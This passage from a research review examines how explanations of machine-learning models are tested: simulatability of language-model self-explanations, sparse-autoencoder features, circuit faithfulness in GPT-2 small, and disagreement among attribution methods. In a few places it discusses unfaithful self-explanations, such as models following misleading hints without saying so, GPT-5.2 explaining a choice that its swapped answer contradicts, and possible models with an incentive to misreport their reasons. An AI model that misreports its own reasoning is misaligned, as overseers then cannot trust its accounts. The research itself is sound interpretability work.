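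normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, for example, the normalised gain is 10/30, or one third. The 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%. The gain averaged 43% on questions about diabetes but 6% on moral dilemmas. For a few combinations of model and dataset, explanations made no measurable difference or made predictions worse.

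Even a perfect explanation could not bring the gain to 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For one model with a measured gain of 36%, Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain at 78%, so randomness accounts for only part of the gap between 36% and 100%.

A gain doesn't prove that the model had information about how it reached its answer, because any sensible discussion of the case might help the predictor. To control for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another model, which belonged to a different family but had given the same answer.

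| Models explained | Gain with own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better than the substitutes in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. But the substitutes achieved 88 to 95% of the same gain, although they were written without access to the model being explained. Most of the benefit seems to come from describing how a language model would typically reach that answer. Such a description may well be true of the model in question, since these models learn from similar text, but it isn't a report of what happened inside it.

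Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found much smaller benefits when language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers. The predicting models first saw some examples, with or without explanations, and then predicted outputs for new texts. Even without examples, given only the task description and class names, they scored above 70% on several datasets. Half of the classifier's outputs in the test were wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. Scoring above 70% therefore means that the predictors shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

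The content of the explanations made little difference. In a task with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the "dentist" class with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another used "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. Predictors scored 71.2% with either method's explanations. Explanations helped most clearly on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where predictors couldn't solve the task as easily on their own.

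When class names are replaced with labels like "Class 0" to stop a predictor from relying on what it already knows about the classes, an explanation can still score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues showed this with a dummy explanation that only linked "Class 0" to the word "surgeon". It beat every real explanation method, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including such a dummy in every test of this kind. Their predictors were fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, and larger ones may make better use of explanations.

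### Descriptions of internal features

Researchers use a similar test for explanations of a network's internal parts. One such part is a feature, a pattern of internal activity that is strong for some pieces of text and absent for most. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few patterns at a time. A language model reads passages in which a feature is most active and writes a description, such as "names of cities". Then a language model uses only that description to predict where the feature will be active in other passages.

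*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies this test to a language model designed so that only a few of its neurons are active at once. For each of 100 neurons, a predictor had to sort 20 new passages into 10 in which the neuron was active and 10 in which it was inactive. The average accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model, 0.667 for an ordinary model with as many neurons, and 0.565 for a small ordinary model. Guessing would give 0.5.

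The choice of passages affects such results, because a description can fit a feature's strongest activity well but its weaker activity badly. That test sampled active passages in proportion to how active the neuron was, which favours the clearest cases. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that scores fell considerably when the test used only randomly chosen passages.

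Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report a more troubling control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing, and looked for features in them with sparse autoencoders. In many cases, descriptions of these features scored about as well as descriptions of features from the trained models. The gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores fell almost to chance in another control, where each word produced new random noise every time it occurred, so the test does detect when there is no pattern to describe.

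The features of the random networks tended to respond to one word or a handful of words. A network with random weights still passes on information about which word it is processing. The descriptions of these features are accurate, and one like "active on the word *the*" is easy to get right. But a high score doesn't establish that the network learned the feature in training or uses it for anything. Heap and colleagues recommend always reporting the score for a random network alongside it.

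### When a false explanation helps

An explanation can help people predict a model without being faithful to it, or be faithful without helping them. In the AXE example, someone told that the lending model uses the income on the tax return will predict all six decisions correctly, although the model uses only the nearly identical stated income. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but would not help anyone predict what the network will do.

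The choice of test inputs therefore matters a great deal. Mayne and colleagues use real records because artificially altered ones can describe impossible patients, but real records seldom separate two variables that nearly always agree. The altered film reviews in Hase and Bansal's study included phrases that no reviewer would write, such as "vibrant with devoid events". Hase and Bansal defend this by arguing that the model will produce an output for any input, and users may want to know what it is.

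An explanation can also improve predictions simply by revealing the model's answer. If a heat map were red for one class and blue for the other, anyone could use the color to predict the model's answer perfectly without learning anything about how the model works. Colin and colleagues prevent this by hiding the heat maps during the test. The risk is smaller when the test uses altered questions, because the explanation is about the original question, whose answer the predictor already knows.

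The effect of the predictor's skill is harder to remove. An expert may already know what a novice would learn from an explanation, so a lack of gain in prediction accuracy doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. Because the gain depends on the explanation, the predictor and the set of questions, researchers have to report all three.

Defenders of these tests reply that users need explanations in order to predict a model. Rawal and colleagues cite several user studies in support of this view and designed AXE around it. Mayne and colleagues add a practical argument. A common way to catch unfaithful explanations is to add a misleading hint to a question and, if the model follows it, check whether its explanation says so. Newer models follow such hints less often, so this test catches fewer unfaithful explanations, whereas researchers can always measure how well an explanation predicts a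 model's answers.

This is a good defence when the user wants to predict the model's output, as when an applicant wants to know whether a second application would succeed. It is weaker when an auditor has to find out whether a lender uses race or a close correlate of it, which AXE may also fail to show.

Averages can also hide serious failures. Mayne and colleagues found that all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation for 6% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average gain may not be enough where safety is critical, and leave open whether their results would hold for models with an incentive to misreport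 their reasons.

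## Explanations of the internal workings of language models

To study how a language model works, researchers can switch off any attention head or neuron, rerun the model and see what changes. The effect depends on what replaces the component's signal, and very different explanations of the same behaviour can pass the same test, even though this method seems to give explanations of a model's internal workings a firmer basis than attributions have.

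### How researchers find and score a circuit

The usual test case is still the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured the model's performance by the logit difference, its raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

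To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each attention head, they replaced the signal it sends directly to the output with the one it sends for a sentence with three unrelated names. They found that three heads near the end of the network copy the right name to the output. They then looked for the heads that influence those three, and so on back towards the input. In their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer the copying heads away from "John", and the copying heads output the remaining name. Two further heads lower the score of the right name, perhaps to limit the model's losses when it is wrong.

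To score the circuit, the researchers ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This average preserves the grammar of the sentence but removes information about which name is repeated. They left the MLPs, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, unchanged. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so it kept 87% of the performance. This measure is called faithfulness, although it measures only how well a circuit reproduces the model's output.

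A circuit can score well and still leave out much of what the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate circuits that can each do the task, and it combines their results with OR. Either circuit alone reproduces the output, but an explanation that includes only one is incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. They remove the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, and if the circuit is complete, the two should still perform about equally well. In the OR example, an explanation that includes only the first circuit fails this test, because removing that circuit's heads leaves nothing in the explanation, while the full model can still do the task with the second circuit.

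GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They added eight backup heads to the circuit, which then passed the completeness test for randomly chosen sets of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the difference between circuit and model rose as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's whole performance. A smaller circuit without the backups was easier to prove incomplete, but its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so it would have scored better than the fuller circuit on faithfulness alone.

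The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should make it more likely to choose the wrong one. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

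### What replaces the missing signal

The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value, just as an attribution depends on its baseline. Suppose a head always sends a signal of about 5, whatever the names are, and the output depends on that signal. Replacing the signal with zero damages the output, so the head seems essential, but replacing it with its average changes nothing, so the head seems irrelevant. The first ablation reveals that the head is necessary for the computation, and the second reveals that it carries no information about the names.

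Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as it answered questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons also had a similar effect on new questions. However, replacing their values with those from other capital questions left the answer unchanged, because the neurons were almost equally active on every question. Comparison with random neurons, the usual control, did not reveal this. The results from setting neurons to zero are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the 12 neurons help the model to recall capitals.

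In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) surveyed the choices involved in measuring a circuit's faithfulness by ablation and found that seemingly minor ones strongly affect the score. They conclude that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. A faithfulness score therefore applies to a circuit under a particular ablation method, and a score of 87% under one method can't be compared with 87% under another.

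### Every explanation of a tiny network

Many explanations can pass even when the method is fixed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to test candidate explanations exhaustively. Their first example computes XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could, for example, check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and combine the results with OR.

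The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits by running every possible subset of neurons and connections on its own and keeping those that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activity.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that might represent its intermediate steps. To test a candidate set of neurons, they ran the network on one input and replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on another input. The network's output had to match the result of making the same swap in the formula. Researchers regard this as a demanding test because it checks the steps of the computation as well as its result.

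| Question about the XOR network | Answers that passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Which part of the network does the work? | 85 circuits |
| Which logic gates does a given circuit compute? | 536 interpretations on average |
| Which formula does the network follow? | Both of the 2 formulas tested |
| Which neurons represent the formula's steps? | 159 placements for the 2 formulas together |

The first count overstates the variety because it treats circuits that differ by a single connection as separate. The third result is more troubling, because the strictest available test could not show which of two different procedures for computing XOR the network follows.

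Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. Language models are very large and learn many tasks, so the first trend suggests they have more explanations and the second suggests they have fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should show why.

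They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only needs to be useful for a purpose, such as predicting or controlling the model, and doesn't have to be the only one. This is convincing for some purposes. If an engineer wants a smaller network that computes XOR, any of the 85 circuits will do. But an engineer who wants to stop a model from doing something needs to know about all the parts that can do it. In GPT-2 small, for example, disabling only the three copying heads would hardly affect the behaviour, because the backup heads can also produce it. The pragmatic reply also does little to help someone who wants to know which of the two formulas the network follows.

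In these experiments, choosing the simplest circuit, meaning the one with the fewest parts, still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest stricter tests that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out.

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for two that differ. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two circuits that both complete the sentences about names with perfect accuracy but share only 4.1% of their combined parts. According to *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026), the search penalised overlap. The result therefore shows that very different circuits exist for this task, but not that two analysts would normally find them.

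### One model and thousands of analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, estimated how much competent analysts might disagree. The study used GPT-2 small and the task with names throughout but varied seven choices, among them the search method, the type of ablation, the score used to evaluate circuits and the rule for deciding how large a circuit should be. Every option came from published software. Mahale registered the plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of settings. (The plan had 18,480, but one search method crashed every time.)

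A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim of the kind a company might put in its technical documentation. Each claim gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (few, a moderate number or many components). Only 7,561 of the settings produced a claim. Two of these settings chosen at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, that many components in early layers were responsible, made up 41.1% of the total. The second most common, that a few components in late layers were responsible, made up 28.5%.

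Much of the difference between these two claims, which Mahale calls contradictory, comes from circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections produced the early-layer claim, while the late-layer claim came mostly from circuits with 10 or 20 connections. Both claims could be true of a single ranking of connections if the few most important are near the output and most of the next several thousand are near the input. In that case, the analysts would have answered different questions. The table shows how often claims differed when Mahale controlled for some of the choices.

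| Circuits compared | Pairs with different claims |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation score | 59.4% |
| Same number of connections | 27.5% |
| Same number of connections, claims about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits with the same number of connections | 42.3% |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence of real disagreement. Even when two circuits are the same size and the claims mention only layers, more than a quarter of the pairs place the behaviour in different parts of the model. The last row shows that the search methods do find something, because discovered circuits were more stable than random ones once size was controlled for. Without that control, random circuits had looked more stable than the discovered ones (67.7% of pairs differed), but only because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and so always produces the same claim.

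The results cover one small model and one task. Mahale also had to discard 52% of the settings because no circuit met the required standard. This removed 0.3% of the settings for the comprehensiveness score and 78% of those for sufficiency, so comprehensiveness accounts for about half of the remaining circuits. The 73.2% figure therefore describes this collection and is not a good estimate of how often two real analysts would disagree.

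### Different circuits that may do the same thing

Two circuits with different parts may still carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They varied how common the words were in the training data and searched for a separate circuit each time. They found 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

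The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and had different connections. But the connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. The internal signals for the two kinds of words were also interchangeable. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits was enough for at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of words found different circuits too, so Makou and colleagues conclude that a search finds one of many circuits that do the same job. A researcher who compared only the circuits' structure might wrongly conclude that the model copies rare words by a special mechanism.

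They checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. These models used different components for copying and recall, and the tests detected this. For the Pythia models, the tests could still have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, or specialisation within a single component.

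A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers run it. Some studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even connections that the search rejected. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Much of a published circuit's score may therefore come from connections that are not part of it.

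Mahale argues that one mechanism can't explain the conflicting claims about GPT-2 small. If the circuits did the same thing, they should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but this is barely more than chance would produce given how often each circuit was right (Cohen's kappa = 0.015).

Kappa values near zero are weak evidence that the circuits use different mechanisms. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing between the two names, and circuits that guess have no mechanism for the task to share. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, and their kappa was also close to zero. But two such circuits both succeed on at least 90% of sentences, so kappa shows only that their few errors are unrelated. Those errors could come from the ablated parts of the model, which differ between circuits, even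 if the circuits produce their correct answers in the same way.

The two studies also differ in that Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the search method, while Mahale mainly changed the method. To find out whether Mahale's larger circuits share a mechanism, someone would have to exchange signals between them, as Makou and colleagues did. Without that test, a difference in structure does not show that two circuits work differently.

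Similarity between circuits can also mislead. Sheng and Fu compared circuits from two versions of a model trained to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in each version overlapped a great deal. But many heads had equal scores, and the program always broke ties the same way, so it tended to pick the same heads in both. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

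### Separate groups of neurons that change the same answer

In a demonstration published in 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz asked how many neurons must be removed to cause such a change, and whether removing other neurons could have the same effect.

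The experiment used smaller models and two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model needs to work out that the main character is Simba and then that Scar killed his father. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the activity they had when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). An answer flips if the model then scores "Simba" higher than "Scar". Yavuz could test every subset of the 12 neurons because there are only 2¹² = 4,096.

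| Model | Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, answers that two disjoint subsets can each flip | Smallest subset that flips "Scar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 neurons |

Disjoint subsets have no neurons in common. Where they exist, an experimenter who tested only one subset could report that its four neurons determine the answer, while a colleague could report the same about four different neurons.

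Disjoint subsets were more common when the model's answer had a smaller lead over the alternative, and arithmetic can explain this. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead of "Scar" over "Simba" by 1. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, and the 12 neurons contain three separate groups of four. If the lead is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must share at least two neurons. The neurons' real effects roughly added up in this way. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 answers with a lead below 4 and for 4 of the 13 with a larger lead, although Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data.

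These results don't show that the model has several mechanisms that each produce the right answer. When both inputs to an AND are 1, changing either one to 0 flips the output, but neither input could have produced the output of 1 alone. Similarly, a computation that needs many neurons can fail when any of several groups is disturbed. By contrast, the backup heads in GPT-2 small can perform the usual heads' function when those heads can't.

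Disruption alone also accounted for part of the effect. When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activity with activity from an unrelated question, the right answer's lead still typically shrank by about 85 to 92%, compared with 152 to 189% for the matching first step. The study covers at most 11 questions per model, and Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the models' scores without checking what the models would write.

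### When the score prefers the worse circuit

If many circuits are available, researchers need a score to choose between them. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores are a good basis for that choice. They ran four search programs 30 times each on four tasks, including the one with names, and compared circuits of equal size from the same program.

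Their faithfulness score measures how closely a circuit's probabilities for its possible answers match those of the full model on 100 prompts. To judge which circuit was really better, they counted how often each circuit's answer agreed with the full model's on 100 other prompts (for a task about years, they counted how often the answer was valid). In both cases they ablated the rest of the model by resampling, which replaces each signal with the signal from another prompt.

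| Search program | Pairs in which the score preferred the worse circuit | Average difference in behaviour in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The score is informative, since choosing at random would be wrong about half the time. Most of its mistakes involved circuits of nearly equal quality, so on average they made little difference. Some mistakes are expected because a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall and still get slightly more answers wrong.

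The mistakes were much more serious when calculating the score involved replacing signals with zeros. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues swapped some parts of known circuits for others. On the task about years, the worse circuit got the higher score with zeros in 53% of pairs, about as often as expected by chance, and that circuit was on average 26 points worse.

Geng and colleagues attribute the score's mistakes to ablation, which replaces the signals a circuit normally receives from the rest of the model. A circuit may then score well because it copes with the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 clear cases in which the score preferred the worse circuit, and restored some of the model's original signals without changing either circuit. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that made the score prefer the better circuit, on new prompts as well. This is good evidence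 that signals from outside the circuits can determine which one scores higher. But they tried up to 50 sets of signals in each case, so one would also want to know how often such a search makes the score switch from the better circuit to the worse one.

The test of which circuit is better has the same weakness, because it also relies on ablation. Geng and colleagues measured behaviour by resampling throughout, so when they report that a score based on zeros led to the worse circuit, they mean worse under resampling. A researcher who preferred zeros could argue that resampling led to the wrong choice. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce a model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses.

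### Planted circuits

Researchers can check a score against the actual mechanism only in a model whose mechanism they know. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, provides small transformers, the type of network used for language models, in which known components carry out a specified computation. These components provide a correct answer for testing circuits, as planted watermarks do for heat maps. Geng and colleagues used ten of the InterpBench tasks.

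Tests with planted circuits showed that a faithfulness score can rate a wrong circuit above one known to be right. On one task, the score with zeros rated an altered circuit above the planted one in 72% of comparisons, even though the altered circuits reproduced the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. With resampling, this happened in about 1% of comparisons on the same task, and the difference in behaviour was tiny.

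Other circuits can also match the model's behaviour better than the planted one does. On another task, the planted circuit agreed with the full model on 97.8% of answers, while the circuits found by each of the four programs averaged between 98.5% and 100%. If we chose by behaviour alone, we would reject the mechanism known to be right. Only a planted circuit could have provided this direct evidence that reproducing a model's outputs is different from describing its mechanism.

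InterpBench specifies which components of a planted circuit perform the computation, but Geng and colleagues compared circuits by their connections, so they had to decide which connections belonged to the circuit. For one task, the 30 listed connections left out part of the computation, and reproducing the full computation required 587. Geng and colleagues also found that the score made mistakes less often on these models than on ordinary language models, so good results on planted circuits may overstate how well the score works on ordinary models.

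### Whether learned features are more unique

Circuits made of attention heads and neurons are hard to interpret partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore study the features that a sparse autoencoder learns as it reconstructs a layer's activations. If these were the model's true building blocks, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same features.

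Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model often find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to break up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model really uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey, lists this instability as a known failure mode of the method.

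Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on a layer of GPT-2. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity, and they counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had one with a similar direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30%, because the models, numbers of features and matching rules were different.

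Most features were either stable, reappearing almost always, or unstable, reappearing almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. Descriptions of unstable features tended to mention fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable features more often corresponded to phrases and broader meanings.

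Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the space in every autoencoder, so they were not simply noise. A hiker's position can be given as distances north and east or as distances north-east and north-west, and neither pair of directions is the true one. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the directions each autoencoder learns within the shared region are similarly arbitrary. If so, the region is a property of the model, and the individual features within it depend partly on the random start.

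Training a sparse autoencoder on more data helps, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that it has had enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). On the language model Gemma-2-2B, autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of their features closely matched one of its features. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%. Scores for the descriptions of features did not improve consistently with more data, so they would not have revealed this difference.

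Ghosh and colleagues also prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will eventually learn the same features, but only under certain conditions. One is that the training objective has a single best set of features, ignoring their order. If several sets are equally good, as in the hiker's case, the autoencoders may learn different features even with more data.

Other researchers are trying to change the training itself. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports a method that makes features more similar across random starts. It also disputes the gains of an earlier approach, archetypal autoencoders, attributing them to runs that started from the same weights. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that researchers can check whether two runs agree, even though they can't check features against the true concepts in a language model. If the runs disagree, at least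 one has failed to find the true features, assuming there are any. Agreement doesn't show that the features are correct, because two runs of the same method can make the same mistake.

Using features doesn't solve the problems of attribution either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small network to judge film reviews from autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, then calculated how much each feature contributed to its judgments. SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But when they changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured its preference for "wonderful" over "awful", the size of the effects correlated with the attributions at only 0.20 to 0.28, and the attributions did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. Some of this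 gap may arise because the attributions explained the small network, while the experiment measured GPT-2.

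## Disagreement between explanations in practice and in law

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their jobs at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

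Almost all of the data scientists (24) ignored differences between the numbers LIME and SHAP gave, because LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP reports shares of a total. But most expected the methods to agree on which variables matter most and in which direction they push the prediction. One had seen two explanations of a refused loan, the first counting a bankruptcy towards the refusal and the second counting it against the refusal. This data scientist would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation.

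Even correct explanations can fail to meet this expectation. The hypothetical lender's model scores applicants as income minus twice their debt, so its gradient is 1 for income and −2 for debt. For the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12, the contributions relative to the average applicant were −10 for income and +6 for debt. Both explanations are correct, but the gradient ranks debt first while the contributions rank income first, and the two explanations have opposite signs for each variable.

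### Measuring disagreement

Krishna and colleagues turned the interview answers into six measures of agreement. Suppose two methods explain the same output with these attributions:

| Variable | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | +8 | +9 |
| Income | +6 | −5 |
| Age | +4 | +1 |
| Savings | +2 | +3 |
| Rent | +1 | +2 |

Four of the measures use only the top variables (here, the top four), ranked by size regardless of sign. The other two compare the order of all the variables that interest the user.

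| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top variables that both methods name (debt, income, savings) | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | Those in the same position (debt, income) | 2/4 |
| Sign agreement | Those with the same sign (debt, savings) | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same position and sign (debt) | 1/4 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.7 |
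| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of variables in the same order | 8/10 |

Agreement between the same two explanations ranges from 0.25 to 0.8 depending on the measure, so saying that two methods "mostly agree" means little without naming the measure.

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods, four datasets and eight models. One dataset describes 4,937 criminal defendants using seven variables, and the models predict whether COMPAS, a commercial risk score, rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Sampling error can't explain much of this disagreement. With only seven variables, the researchers could compute the Shapley values exactly, and they ran the other sampling methods until more samples hardly changed the results.

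Gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures how quickly the model's output changes with each variable, while the second multiplies that rate by the variable's value or its distance from the baseline. The same pattern appeared for logistic regression, a very simple model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with model complexity because the methods become less likely to reach the true explanation and miss it in different ways. That may be partly why, but the methods would disagree even if none of them made errors.

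For most pairs of methods tested on news articles, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same position in both rankings. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top words, which overstates the disagreement because words can change places and still be near the top. Gradients and gradient times input, for example, shared 61% of their top words. High values can also mislead. On the COMPAS data, the measures used the top five of seven variables, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their variables on average.

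For photographs, agreement between methods depended on the size of the image regions they scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored segments of the image, shared 95% of their top segments. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares how SHAP and LIME rank the variables in a credit-risk model across 100 explained cases. The two methods shared eight of their top ten variables, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.43, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). LIME's most important variable, whether the borrower owns a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. A bank would get much the same list of relevant variables from either method, but a different answer about which variable is most important.

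### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network to 25 people, about half of them academics. When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one of the explanations to rely on or answer "it depends". They picked KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time.

A third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables. Some of these reasons were sensible, such as the objection that a gradient describes only very small changes. In another 32%, participants said one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgment of plausibility. One participant remarked that gradient times input gave weight only to the sensitive variables, age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. If the network does rely on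 race, an auditor needs an explanation that shows this, even if it looks implausible.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as choosing the method that was easiest to run, and five had no way to decide. The other two proposed a measure such as fidelity to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners either choose arbitrarily or don't know what to do, therefore comes from 12 people out of 14.

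### Agreement as evidence of correctness

When no correct explanation is known, some researchers have tested an explanation method by checking whether it agrees with other methods. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights don't explain a model's output, because the weights ranked words differently from established attribution methods. Later papers presented closer agreement with those methods as an improvement. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) asked whether the established methods agree with one another.

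One study used LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP to explain 500 outputs from each of five language datasets. It compared the methods using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average correlations exclude comparisons between a SHAP approximation and the method it builds on.

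| Network | Attribution methods with each other | Attribution methods with attention |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM (an older design that reads words in sequence) | 0.4281 | 0.1814 |
| DistilBERT (a small transformer) | 0.1088 | 0.1658 |
| Both | 0.2684 | 0.1736 |

For DistilBERT, a correlation of 0.1088 means that two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. The attribution methods agreed even less with each other than with attention, so they would also fail Jain and Wallace's standard.

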